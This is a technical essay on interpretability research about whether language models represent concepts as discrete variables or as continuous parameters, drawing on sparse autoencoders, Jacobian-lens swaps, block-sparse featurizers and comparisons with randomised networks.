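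The model even uses lookups for arithmetic. When it adds 36 and 59, one path estimates that the sum is near 92, while another uses a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which promotes sums ending in 5. The lookup handles the last digit, which jumps as the inputs change, whereas the rough size of the sum changes smoothly. The same feature is active on some journal citations, where the volume number and the founding year have to add up to the publication year. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

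The replacement model limits what these graphs can establish. It doesn't fully reproduce the original's activations, so each graph contains uninterpretable error terms, and it copies the original's attention patterns without explaining them. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. The features are also sparse by design, so a parameter that is always active would probably show up as many narrow features, as the circle did in Michaud and colleagues' experiments. The change from "Austin" to "Sacramento" is better evidence because it happened in the original model, but it shows only that the edited features carried the state, not that they were the model's own units.

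### Contents the model can name

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, reported similar interventions that did not depend on a sparse dictionary trained on activations. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and defined a direction for each token (a word or word fragment) in its vocabulary. If $a_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and text position $t$, they calculated

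$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial a_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial a_{\ell,t}}\right],$$

the average effect of a small change at that point on the final layer at the same or a later position $t'$, across a thousand prompts. Multiplying by the model's output weights gives the direction that, on average, makes the model more likely to say a given token, now or later. They call the method the *Jacobian lens*. The *J-space* is the set of activations that a few of these directions can make up, usually no more than 25.

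In one prompt, the model had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The direction for "spider" is active in the middle layers, although the word never occurs. When the researchers swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activation and left everything perpendicular to those two directions unchanged, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, these swaps made the intended answer rank first in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

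Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly, to check whether the "spider" direction just contained some of the answer "8". Swapping the intermediate concept worked about 17 percent earlier in the network than swapping the answer, so the model was apparently using the concept before it had the answer.

They also constructed a direction for each intermediate concept without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that imply the concept in different ways. They split each direction into the part inside the J-space, which typically held 10 to 15% of its variance, and the remainder. Over 90 questions, swapping the J-space part changed the answer as intended 61% of the time, and swapping the remainder did so 28% of the time. The 28% fell to 6% when they stopped the remainder from altering the concept's J-space contents later in the network. The remainder therefore did little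 for this computation on its own, even though it held most of the variance. This is a good reason not to judge a variable's importance by how much of the activation it explains.

If the model uses one variable for many lookups, replacing that variable should redirect all of them. Gurnee and colleagues replaced "France" with "China" in prompts about the capital, the language and the continent, and got China's answer each time. In a larger test with countries, months, animals and number words, the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Most failures occurred when the original concept's direction was only weakly active.

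Another of their experiments suggests that the model treats such contents as categories. They replaced a country name in sentences like "My sister has always wanted to visit ..." with a mixture of two countries' input vectors and gradually changed the proportions. In early layers, the activation changed roughly in proportion to the mixture. From a little over a third of the way through the network, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched sharply between them. A layer that passed on continuous settings would not have needed to switch this way. But ordinary text never contains such blends, and the switch may only be a way to clean up a corrupted input.

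The model did some tasks without using the nameable contents. With a Spanish passage, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the famous author the model named from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. When the model was asked for the number of characters in a line, a swap that moved counts in the forties to the sixties changed its answer from 46 to 65. When it only had to break lines at the right width, no number words appeared in the lens readings and the same swap had no effect.

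Anthropic also reports that models can still recall simple facts when researchers suppress the J-space. A model given the word "France" probably has another route to "Paris", so looking up a fact by identity doesn't always require the nameable variable, even though swapping that variable can change the answer.

The lens is also built to find directions for single tokens, so it would miss a parameter with no one-word name. The later weights provide evidence that is partly independent of the lens. In the middle layers, the next MLP block amplified the lens's directions about ten times as strongly as random directions, but it gave almost no extra amplification to the output directions of individual neurons. This suggests that later layers are set up to read the contents of these directions, but it doesn't show whether they use each direction as a single variable.

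### Whether "Texas" is one variable

Someone who favours generative parameters can accept all of these results. The vector for Texas may be a joint setting of several parameters, and California another setting of the same ones. A swap changes them all together, so swaps between familiar concepts can't distinguish the two accounts. Some details even fit this reading. Lindsey and colleagues' "Texas" was a group of features, and replacements from outside the United States had to be applied more strongly, as if the later steps depended on values that only states have. In Gurnee and colleagues' experiments, the single word "shark" also brought up "whale", "fish" and "ocean", so its representation looks more like a position among related things than a switch with one label.

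For arbitrary facts such as state capitals, though, no single parameter would have its own effect on the answer, whereas a tail-length parameter lengthens the tail on any animal. Six yes-or-no settings are enough to give each of the fifty states its own code, but changing one setting in the code for Texas might produce the code for Ohio, whose capital has nothing to do with Austin. The settings would identify Texas only in combination, and some later neuron would still have to recognise the whole code, just as $D$ recognised the donkey. On this reading, the rejoinder moves the concept-level variable one step later but doesn't remove it.

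*The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* raises the more radical possibility that a system can act on knowledge without any explicit variable for it. A chess program may prefer one move because of a search two hundred moves deep, without any internal variable that represents the reason. A network might likewise get from Dallas to Austin partly through a collection of associations, and the shortcut in Lindsey and colleagues' graph is consistent with this. The essay also argues that a feature's meaning is its use in the network, and that this meaning can differ from one part of the network to another. For example, the step that retrieves a capital may use the Texas vector only to distinguish Texas from other states, while a step that compares the areas of two states could use the same vector only for Texas's size.

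## Two intermediate positions

A network that both draws animals and recalls facts about them can use parameters such as size and tail length as well as the concept "elephant". Two proposals describe how one layer could serve both purposes. A commenter made the first in December 2023, in reply to Bushnaq's animal-drawing network, and Bushnaq made the second in 2025.

### Many tasks, few at a time

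The commenter agreed that an SAE would misrepresent the animal-drawing network but thought that language models were different. The drawing network has a single task, whereas a language model can do a huge number of tasks and does roughly one of them on any given input. Each task could have its own small set of continuous parameters, as drawing does, but the layer would have far too few dimensions to give every parameter of every task its own coordinate.

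Such a code would also be wasteful, because it could express combinations that hardly ever occur. The commenter imagined a state that simultaneously specifies the height of the animal being drawn, the mood of a Latin sentence, a position inside a piece of Rust code and the politics of an op-ed's author. A network can save space by not representing such combinations. The code is then dense within a task, where the parameters combine freely and are all in use together, but sparse across tasks, which reuse the same dimensions.

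Suppose a model has 10,000 tasks with 50 parameters each, or 500,000 parameters, and a layer of 4,000 dimensions. If three tasks are active at a time, only 150 parameters are in use. Let each task represent its parameters along 50 random unit vectors that are perpendicular to each other, and let the parameters in use have values of about 1. Parameters of the same task then don't interfere. Vectors from different tasks have dot products of around $1/\sqrt{4000}$, or 0.016, in size. A neuron that reads one parameter of an active task therefore picks up an error of about 0.016 from each of the 100 parameters of the other two tasks. These errors have random signs and partly cancel, so the total error is about $\sqrt{100} \times 0.016 = 0.16$, which is small compared with a value of 1. If all 10,000 tasks were active at once, the error would be about 11.

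Later layers could also detect which tasks are active, because the part of the activation in an active task's 50 dimensions has a length of about 7, compared with about 1.4 for an inactive task.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) separates two claims that such estimates tend to combine. The first is that a layer stores features linearly, with each feature adding its own direction to the activation. The second is that later steps can recover the features linearly, through a projection. If later steps may use nonlinear methods, classical results on sparse signals imply that a layer can store $m$ features, $k$ of them active, in a number of dimensions proportional to $k \log(m/k)$. For 150 active parameters out of 500,000, this is about 1,200 dimensions before the constant factor. The commenter expected linear recovery, because a part of the network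 that needs an animal's height should not need a nonlinear step to find it. The network in the example could recover parameters linearly with an error of 0.16.

Having many tasks may also change what an SAE learns. A thousand narrow entries for every task would add up to 10 million, while one entry per parameter would require only 500,000. The sparsity penalty still favours narrow entries, but an SAE whose dictionary is too small to hold 10 million of them may learn the parameters instead. The commenter therefore expected the failure Bushnaq described mainly when a large dictionary covers only one task.

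This proposal's weak point is the word "task". A sentence about a giraffe's height involves English grammar, zoology and units of measurement, and nobody has shown that a language model's computation divides into units that switch on and off separately.

### Sums of points on manifolds

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* gives a formal model with the same structure, in which manifolds take the place of tasks. Let $\mathcal{M}_1, \dots, \mathcal{M}_N$ be manifolds in activation space, and let $S$ be the small set of them that are active on a given input. Then

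$$a = \sum_{i \in S} p_i, \qquad p_i \in \mathcal{M}_i .$$

Each active manifold contributes one point, and the activation is the sum of these points. In Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, the activations for colours lie near a bowl-shaped surface, where hue varies around the bowl and lightness varies along the other dimension. A colour would contribute a point on that surface, and other things in the same text would contribute points on other surfaces.

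Ordinary linear features are the special case in which each $\mathcal{M}_i$ is a ray, meaning all the non-negative multiples of a single direction $d_i$. Then $p_i = f_i d_i$, and the sum becomes $\sum_{i \in S} f_i d_i$, which is the sparse-dictionary formula without the bias.

A manifold can take up more dimensions than it has parameters. For example, one angle gives a position on a circle, but the circle takes up two dimensions. If $\mathcal{M}_i$ takes up $k_i$ dimensions, superposition occurs when the $k_i$ add up to more than the dimension of the layer. In the example with 10,000 tasks, they add up to 500,000 in a layer with 4,000 dimensions. The paper uses the model because it allows precise statements, and doesn't claim that networks satisfy it.

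In this model, a concept's representation specifies whether its manifold is active and where on the manifold the point lies. Fel, Kowal and Byun illustrate this in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* with a tree, which may be a sapling or a redwood, green or bare, a birch or a willow. Bushnaq's 2023 example represented "tree" as a single number, while this model represents it as a region. Whether the manifold is active could serve as a concept-level variable, and the position on it as a set of generative parameters.

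The two may not be equally easy for later weights to read. For a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin, any readout direction in its plane gives positive values on one half of the circle and negative values on the other, so no single projection signals that the manifold is active. Four ReLU neurons that read the two axes in both directions can signal this, because their outputs add up to between 1 and 1.41 everywhere on the circle and to 0 when the circle is inactive. If the circle's plane doesn't pass through the origin, one projection perpendicular to the plane is enough.

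*Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields* (Yocum, Allen and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that represent a whole function over some space, such as a distribution of beliefs. It proves that the geometry of the space's embedding determines which functions the network can represent linearly. The same reasoning applies to linear readouts from a manifold. On a plain circle, every linear readout is a wave with one peak per turn, so a network that needs a sharper response must use a threshold or embed the angle in more dimensions.

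### Block-sparse featurizers

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, turned the manifold model into a method for analysing activations. Most of them work at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and Bushnaq is a co-author. A *block-sparse featurizer* is a dictionary that groups its directions into $G$ blocks of $b$ directions each. If $D_g$ holds the directions of block $g$ and $z_g$ holds its $b$ coefficients, the aim is to minimise

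$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big\lVert a - \sum_{g=1}^{G} D_g z_g \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \times (\text{number of blocks with } z_g \neq 0).$$

The penalty depends on how many blocks are active, not on how many coefficients a block uses, so the code can be dense within a block and sparse across blocks. Fel and colleagues derive this objective from the manifold model by also assuming that each manifold lies in a $b$-dimensional subspace, blocks switch on independently, an active block's coefficients are equally likely to be anywhere within a ball, and the noise is Gaussian. For a known dictionary, the most probable code is then the one that minimises the objective.

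Finding the exact minimum is too slow, so they built three approximations. The first keeps the $k$ blocks whose coefficient vectors are longest and sets the rest to zero. The second does the same but also requires the directions within a block to be perpendicular, and uses those directions for encoding as well as decoding. The third shortens every block's coefficient vector by a learned amount, which sets the short ones to zero. None of them applies a ReLU to the coefficients, because that would exclude the parts of the subspace where coefficients are negative.

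All three select blocks by length, which doesn't change when the axes within a block rotate, so the method identifies a subspace but no particular axes in it. Although such a dictionary can show that some parameters belong together, it can't show which quantities the later layers use.

Fel and colleagues first tested the method on synthetic data. They placed 128 factors in a space of 128 dimensions. Half were single directions and half were curved shapes such as circles, spheres and helices, so the factors needed about 237 dimensions in total. Each data point was a sum of points from four factors. For each factor, the researchers found the best-matching block and measured how much of the factor's variance it reconstructed. The method's three versions averaged between 93% and 97%, and a calculation that used the true subspaces reached 99%. An ordinary SAE reached 53%, even though it was allowed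 as many entries per factor as the factor had dimensions. Because the researchers built the data to satisfy the method's assumptions, these scores show that the method can find such structure, but not that real networks have it.

A rival method, which assigns each data point to a single region of activation space, reached 38%. When Fel and colleagues kept its regions but added up contributions from several of them, the score rose to 88%. The difference matters for the commenter's proposal that *roughly* one task is active at a time. If exactly one were active, choosing a region would be enough, but if two or three were active, the method would have to separate their summed contributions.

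For real activations the true factors are unknown, so the researchers compared dictionaries by how many bits they need to describe an activation to a given accuracy. Blocks need fewer bits to specify which entries are active. Naming 8 active blocks out of 4,096 takes about 81 bits. If each block has three directions, naming the same 24 directions individually out of 12,288 takes about 247 bits. But a block needs coefficients for all its directions, including any that contribute little.

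Fel and colleagues ran this comparison on DINOv3, a vision model that learns from unlabelled images. They chose an accuracy of about 80% of the variance, since coarser activations hardly affected image classification or segmentation until accuracy fell below that level. Depth estimation needed about 90%. The version with perpendicular directions gave the shortest descriptions with blocks of two to four dimensions, and it beat single directions at every dictionary size and sparsity level. When directions within a block were unconstrained, the best block size was between one and three, so the advantage over single directions was less clear. Fel and colleagues trust the direction of the effect more than any exact size.

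Blocks that could use sixteen dimensions used two to four on average. These blocks are far smaller than the commenter's fifty-parameter tasks, and they correspond to things like arches and hands rather than whole tasks. The measure also gives little weight to low-variance dimensions, which can still matter to a computation, as Gurnee and colleagues' swaps showed.

Some of the blocks look like generative parameters. The researchers rendered twelve three-dimensional models, including a rabbit, a cow and a teapot, while moving a simulated sun. The length of one block's contribution followed the true brightness at every height of the sun, and another block tracked the amount of cast shadow. Both did so for all twelve models, so they depended on the lighting rather than the kind of object. A third block covered a continuous range from cabbage to cauliflower. Images synthesised to match points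 along this range changed gradually from leaves to florets, with no sign of a separate variable for each vegetable.

Blocks also detected the categories of a standard image collection better than single SAE entries did. However, the comparison used the category labels to fit the best direction within each block, which isn't possible for a single entry. The DINOv3 dictionaries came from the model's final layer, so none of these results shows how later layers use the blocks.

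The researchers also re-examined InceptionV1, an older image-recognition network with neurons that each respond to curves at a narrow range of angles. SAE entries divided up the angles similarly, but a single block stayed active for all of them. As a curve rotated through a full turn, 59% of the variation in the block's contribution came from a wave that repeats every 360 degrees, 18% from one every 180 degrees, and 12% from one every 120 degrees. In a control with noise of matched energy, the 180- and 120-degree waves accounted for only 0.04% each.

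The extra waves allow sharper readouts. A readout of the first wave alone falls to zero 90 degrees from its peak, while an equal mixture of all three, $\cos\theta + \cos 2\theta + \cos 3\theta$, falls to zero at 45 degrees. A neuron that reads only the second wave responds equally to a curve and the same curve turned upside down, and Fel and colleagues use this to explain why the responses of some known curve detectors repeat every 180 degrees. On this account, the narrow detectors and the continuous angle are both real, and the detectors are readouts of the angle's embedding.

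An experiment on Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator, tested whether position within a block affects the output. The researchers asked for a pretzel and held the "pretzel" block at a chosen value during four steps of image generation. Different values gave pretzels with different twists and knots. They did the same for hats and cups of coffee, generating an image at every point of a grid laid over each block. Neighbouring points gave similar images, but the axes of the grid had no clear meaning. These examples suggest that later computation responds to position within a block, but they do not identify parameters such as the angle of a hat's brim.

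Fel and colleagues suspect that block sparsity would work poorly for language and video if applied directly. The best evidence for dense codes within sparse units comes from a different kind of network than the language models the commenter was discussing.

### A thousand animals in fifty dimensions

In Bushnaq's 2025 example, a language model represents a thousand animals as directions $v_1, \dots, v_{1000}$ in a single fifty-dimensional subspace. The subspace also contains fifty attribute directions $u_1, \dots, u_{50}$, for size, furriness and so on, so each animal is a particular combination of attribute values. Some circuits (groups of weights that do one job) read the animal directions, for instance to look up facts about elephants. Others read the attribute directions, for instance to infer that a furry animal in a room could be a problem for people with allergies. Circuits that deal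 with houses or economies also use the size direction.

Let all these directions have length 1, and let the attribute directions be perpendicular to each other. When the input is about an elephant, the part of the activation in this subspace is $a = v_e$. Fifty perpendicular directions span the subspace, so the attributes reconstruct the activation completely:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{50} (u_j \cdot a)\, u_j = a .$$

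The animals also reconstruct it completely, with a coefficient of 1 for the elephant and 0 for the others. A dictionary that included both sets at their true strengths would therefore produce $2a$. Halving all the coefficients fixes the total, but the elephant entry then has a strength of 0.5, while the elephant circuit still receives $v_e \cdot a = 1$. Written in terms of the halved entries, what the circuit receives is

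$$v_e \cdot a = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(v_e \cdot v_e) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{50} (u_j \cdot a)(v_e \cdot u_j) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Half of the circuit's input appears to come from the elephant entry and half from the fifty attribute entries, although the circuit reads only one direction. The allergy circuit has the same problem, with half its input spread over the animal entries. The following table shows how the number of connections depends on the dictionary for a model with one circuit per animal and one per attribute, ignoring small overlaps between different animals.

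| Dictionary | Connections to the elephant circuit | Connections to the furriness circuit | Connections to all 1,050 circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals only | 1 | 1,000 | 51,000 |
| Attributes only | 50 | 1 | 50,050 |
| Both, at half strength | 51 | 1,001 | 101,050 |

Each circuit reads a single direction, so a description based on the circuits would need only 1,050 connections. On any one input, few animals are active and most connections carry no signal, but the few connections that matter differ from input to input.

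Bushnaq used his example to separate three assumptions that researchers often make together: that each feature is a single number, that later weights can approximately recover it through a projection, and that the activation is the sum of every feature multiplied by its direction. The example satisfies the first two but not the third. In Garg and colleagues' terms, all 1,050 variables are linearly accessible, but the activation is not the sum of all 1,050.

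Two random directions in fifty dimensions have a dot product of around $1/\sqrt{50}$, or 0.14, so an elephant produces a small readout for each of the other 999 animals. If those readouts stayed in the sum, the total would be about $20a$ instead of $a$. The network can remove them with a threshold. A neuron that computes $\text{ReLU}(v_e \cdot a - 0.5)$ gives 0.5 for an elephant and most likely 0 for every other animal. A single projection can pick out each animal here, unlike the donkey in the earlier table of party emblems, because all the animal vectors have the same length and each one projects farthest onto its own direction. Similar animals, such as leopards and cheetahs, would lie closer together than random directions and would need a higher threshold.

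Bushnaq had no measurements of a real model to support the example, and he called his view a guess. He held it because language models seem to contain very many circuits, and he saw no obvious need for them to share one set of directions.

### Can the model represent a tiny elephant?

A commenter who posts as chanind objected that this model has no real variable for "elephant". The elephant vector is just the sum of attributes that elephants usually have, including large size, so the model could not represent a tiny elephant. A true concept of an elephant would need a label direction, separate from the attributes, that stays the same whatever the animal looks like. Without that label, a tiny, furry, pink elephant with no trunk would have the same activation as a rabbit with the same fifty attribute values, and no later layer could distinguish them.

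Bushnaq accepted that the model can't attach arbitrary attribute values to an animal, but he said it can still represent a tiny elephant. The model can add an attribute to the animal vector. The elephant vector has length 1 and fifty coefficients, so a typical coefficient is about $1/\sqrt{50}$, or 0.14. Suppose the size coefficient has this value and the model represents "tiny" by subtracting one unit of size. The size readout becomes $0.14 - 1 = -0.86$, and the elephant readout falls from 1 to 0.86. Circuits for elephant facts and for small things can both still respond. A model could instead give tiny elephants their own vector, as if they were a separate species that looks like a small elephant.

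The interference adds up with each unusual attribute. Chanind's elephant differs from a normal one in four attributes. If each lowers the elephant readout by 0.14, the readout falls to about 0.43, below the threshold of 0.5 in the earlier example, and the model no longer recalls facts about elephants. After about seven such changes, the readout falls to zero. Bushnaq replied that a code with random directions has a similar limit, on the order of $\sqrt{50}$ attributes at once. He also accepted that a "cute rabbit" comes out cuter than either "cute" or "rabbit" alone, and compared this side effect to how associations work in his own mind.

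He considered the missing label a detail he could change. The thousand animals could lie in a hundred-dimensional subspace, with fifty dimensions for attributes and fifty for random labels. He expected the trouble with dictionaries to remain, though he said he should double-check this. Whether it remains depends on what the fact circuits read. If they read only the label, a dictionary of fifty attributes and a thousand labels reconstructs the activation and gives every circuit one connection, as chanind wanted. If they read the whole animal vector, each circuit again connects to all fifty attributes. Reading the whole vector gives a stronger signal (1 instead of about 0.71, if the two parts are equally long), and training might never penalise it. As chanind suggested, a circuit for elephants may actually respond to "elephant and grey" if no pink elephant ever appeared in the data.

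Another commenter asked what would happen if further training taught the model a new attribute, such as the Scrabble score of an animal's name. Older circuits would keep reading the old sum of attributes, while new circuits would read a sum that included the Scrabble score. If the model had a separate label for elephants, the old and new circuits would have something in common that could be called "elephant". Bushnaq answered that further training can shift an elephant direction in any model, so that old and new circuits read slightly different directions. A good method should then report two related variables instead of merging them.

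### What the later weights should read

The two proposals are compatible. Bushnaq's animals could occupy one fifty-dimensional block in a sum with many others, and the rest of the layer could work as the commenter described. Neither proposal implies that fifty numbers can summarise everything in a language model's layer, and both allow the layer to compute with continuous parameters. A block-sparse featurizer might find the animals' subspace, but that would not show whether circuits read fifty attributes from it, a thousand animals, or both.

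If a task's later weights compute with its parameters, as the commenter supposed for an animal's height, their readout directions inside that subspace should cluster around about fifty axes. Bushnaq's model predicts a second, larger group of readout directions there, each pointing at a particular animal. It also predicts that the animal circuits would respond more weakly the more unusual an animal was, unless they read a separate label.

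The proposals also differ on whether a direction keeps its meaning across tasks. On the commenter's account, different tasks reuse the same dimensions for unrelated purposes, so a neuron that reads an animal's height should receive only noise when the text is about the economy. In Bushnaq's model, the size direction represents size for elephants, houses and economies, and a circuit that reads it should respond to all three.

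## Whether sparse dictionaries can tell concepts from parameters

Sparse autoencoders have supplied much of the evidence for concept-level variables in language models, but researchers usually train them on activations alone. Bushnaq objects that activations contain regularities of the data as well as the variables a network computes with. Apollo Research's hypothetical network, whose two inputs always fall on a curve, shows how hard it is to separate these regularities from the variables.

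### A curve the network ignores

Suppose that $y = x^2$ for every data point, and that some layer holds the pair $(x, y)$. One network uses $x$ and $y$ as independent inputs and outputs $x + y$. Another has learned the relationship, so it reads only $x$ and outputs $x + x^2$. The two networks give the same output for every data point, such as 6 for $(2, 4)$. Their activations at this layer are identical, so an SAE would return the same dictionary for both, probably with entries for short stretches of the parabola. The networks differ only in their later weights and in their outputs for points off the curve, such as $(2, 1)$, where the first outputs 3 and the second outputs 6.

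The first network is the one that does not represent the curve. If a researcher trained the SAE on points from all over the plane, the entries for stretches of the parabola would disappear, although the network would be the same. Apollo Research notes that the features an SAE finds in practice also depend heavily on its training data.

A network can also use a curve but divide it differently from the dictionary. In another of Apollo's examples, each of an SAE's 500 entries covers a tiny segment of a curve in ten dimensions. The later layers compute with 100 directions, which divide most of the curve more coarsely than the SAE does but a few crucial segments much more finely, so few of the 500 entries would match anything the network uses. Apollo found a set of narrow entries like this in GPT-2 small, an early language model, where the curve represents a word's position in the text. They didn't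 establish how the later layers divide that curve.

### Dictionaries for untrained networks

If SAEs pick up regularities in the data, they should find some even in a network that has learned nothing. A commenter who replied to Bushnaq in 2023 had already tested this with two collaborators. They trained SAEs on the MLP blocks of Pythia-70m, a 70-million-parameter language model, then randomised its weights and trained SAEs again on the same kind of text. The second set of dictionaries looked bad, with most entries active on more than 10% of tokens in no obvious pattern. The most interesting entries responded to a single token, such as "man". When the researchers randomised everything except the embeddings (the vectors that represent the input tokens), the best entries responded to a few related tokens, such as "make", "makes" and "making".

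Another commenter recalled that the average similarity was above 0.95 between dictionaries trained on the same model from different random starts, but below 0.3 between dictionaries for a trained model and a randomised one.

The first commenter also had theoretical reasons to expect that SAEs mostly find what a network has learned. A model trained to predict text has to learn most of the correlations in it, so few clusters in its activations should come from structure in the data that the model hasn't learned. SAE training also favors entries that can be combined. Suppose the activations form clusters around $w$, $x$, $y$, $z$ and $y + z$, and a dictionary has room for two entries. If those entries are $y$ and $z$, the dictionary can also reconstruct the cluster around $y + z$ without a third entry.

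The results were less clear in larger models. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with the same models before training, and with versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. Some of these randomized versions kept the original embeddings. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred, so that no token had a consistent meaning.

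For 100 entries from each SAE, a language model wrote an explanation of what activated the entry, then used the explanation to judge whether marked tokens in other texts activated the entry too. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained ones, which fits the result from 2023.

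Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each entry's activity was spread over different tokens, and here they found a difference. In the trained models, the spread increased from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In the randomised models, it was usually lower and didn't increase. An entry that responds to only one token is very easy to explain, so it gets a high score even if the network has computed nothing.

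Random layers can preserve sparse structure because of simple algebra. If an input is a sum of a few directions, $x = \sum_i f_i d_i$, then multiplying it by any weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = \sum_i f_i\,(W d_i),$$

which is a sum of equally few directions. Text is already sparse in this sense, since any particular word is rare. In small experiments, passing word vectors through a random two-layer network even made them somewhat easier to describe sparsely. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs extracted much more from trained chess models than from random ones. They suggest that useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, need not be sparse in the data the way word meanings are.

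A high score on a random network therefore weakens the inference from an interpretable entry to a concept-level variable. It doesn't support generative parameters either, because a random network has learned neither kind of variable. If entries scored well in the trained network and badly in the random one, that would show that training had produced some structure, but not that later layers use the entries. Bushnaq's animal-drawing network would give the same result.

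### Random parts inside the dictionary

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* keeps the language model trained and instead fixes part of the SAE at random values. One version freezes the entries' directions at their random starting values. Another freezes the encoder weights at random values and trains only the directions and the threshold at which each entry becomes active. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, training can change the directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

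On Google's language model Gemma-2-2B, a fully trained SAE explained 85% of the variance with 160 entries active at a time. The soft-frozen version explained 79%, the version with fixed encoders 60%, and the version with fixed directions 58%. The soft-frozen version was also nearly as interpretable as the fully trained SAE. Only about 30% of the entries with fixed encoders scored above 0.7 on the interpretability test, where guessing gives 0.5.

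An editing test gave a similar ranking. The researchers swapped some entries for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and checked whether the model then placed Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French. Trained SAEs scored 0.72 to 0.74, soft-frozen ones scored up to 0.78, and the other versions mostly scored around 0.6.

Training can still change the soft-frozen SAEs substantially. An entry can end up at $0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$, where $r$ is its starting direction and $u$ is any unit vector perpendicular to it, so it can have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with almost any direction that training favours, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The encoder can also learn when each entry should be active, and the interpretability score depends only on that. The results show that the usual scores hardly depend on whether an entry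 points in exactly the right direction. But interpretability dropped a lot when the encoder was random, which suggests that learning when to activate entries matters.

A synthetic experiment in the same paper is more directly relevant to concepts. The researchers built data from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, almost all of them common, and the fourth recovered 43%. The data consisted entirely of separate, sparse features, the case SAEs were designed for. So a variable's absence from an SAE's dictionary is also poor evidence that the network lacks it.

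### How one variable becomes many entries

Continuous variables cause a different problem. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* describes how an SAE can represent them, assuming that each activation is a sum of points on a few manifolds. In *capture*, a small fixed group of entries reconstructs the whole manifold, and their strengths act as coordinates. In *tiling*, each entry responds only to a limited region of the manifold. Tiling is called *shattering* if different regions activate almost entirely different entries, and *dilution* if the active sets overlap a lot but no small group covers the manifold.

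Suppose a layer represents the time of year as an angle $\theta$ on a circle of radius 1. Captured, this takes a few entries that between them give the two coordinates, $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$. Tiled, like the circle in Michaud and colleagues' experiments, it takes entries centred on different dates $\theta_i$, with strengths proportional to

$$\text{ReLU}\big(\cos(\theta - \theta_i) - t\big).$$

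With a threshold $t$ of 0.9, each entry is active for about 52 days, and seven entries cover the year. With a threshold of 0.99, each is active for about 16 days, and covering the year takes 23 entries. A researcher who read the texts that activate each entry would give it a label such as "early spring", or "the second half of March" in the larger dictionary. The labels would accurately predict when their entries are active, so all the entries would get high interpretability scores. The researcher could not tell from these scores that the layer holds a single angle.

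The dictionary also wouldn't show what the later layers do with the angle. The later layers of a network that estimates hours of daylight could read one direction, because day length rises and falls roughly like a cosine. Those of a network that names the star sign would need thresholds that divide the circle into twelve parts, each a concept-level variable. Since both networks could have the same activations, an SAE could tile the circle the same way in both, and nothing would make its boundaries match the star signs.

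### When a dictionary captures a manifold

The same paper proves a theorem about when a dictionary captures a manifold that takes up $k$ dimensions. The dictionary must contain $k$ entries that span exactly those dimensions, its overall reconstruction error must be small, and the absolute cosine similarity between any two of its entries must be below $1/(2k-1)$. Those $k$ entries then reconstruct the manifold with an error at most proportional to the overall reconstruction error.

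For a circle, the limit on overlap is 1/3. Seven evenly spaced entries for the time of year exceed it, because neighbouring entries have a similarity of 0.62. So the theorem applies to dictionaries that already contain the right entries and no near-duplicates, but it doesn't establish whether training produces such dictionaries. It also replaces the SAE's encoder with an idealised procedure that repeatedly picks the entry that best matches whatever is still unexplained.

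The limit is much stricter for larger groups of parameters. Fifty dimensions require overlaps below 1/99, or about 0.010. A standard geometric bound implies that among 32,768 directions in 4,096 dimensions, at least one pair overlaps by about 0.015. The researchers' smaller dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B are this size, so the theorem can't guarantee that any of them captures a set of parameters as large as Bushnaq's fifty scalars.

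To test the idea on known manifolds, the researchers placed six versions of each of eight shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, at random orientations in 128 dimensions. Each training example was a sum of points from four of the 48 manifolds, plus a tiny amount of noise. They trained SAEs with 512 entries and varied the number that could be active at once from 3 to 25. Capture was highest with about four active entries. The SAEs shattered the manifolds when fewer entries were active and diluted them when many more were.

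Even the best of these SAEs can't have captured most of the manifolds in the strict sense, because four of the shapes take up about ten dimensions on average, and four active entries can't provide ten coordinates. But the experiment shows that the same data can lead to quite different dictionaries depending on a number the researcher chooses.

### Temperatures, years and weekdays in Llama

The researchers then examined layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B with five types of SAE. For each known manifold, they added entries one at a time, starting with the most useful, and measured how well the group reconstructed it. Reconstruction kept improving even after the number of entries was well above the number of dimensions the manifold takes up. This happened even in SAEs that explained more than 85% of the total variance. The researchers concluded that current SAEs dilute manifolds across many entries.

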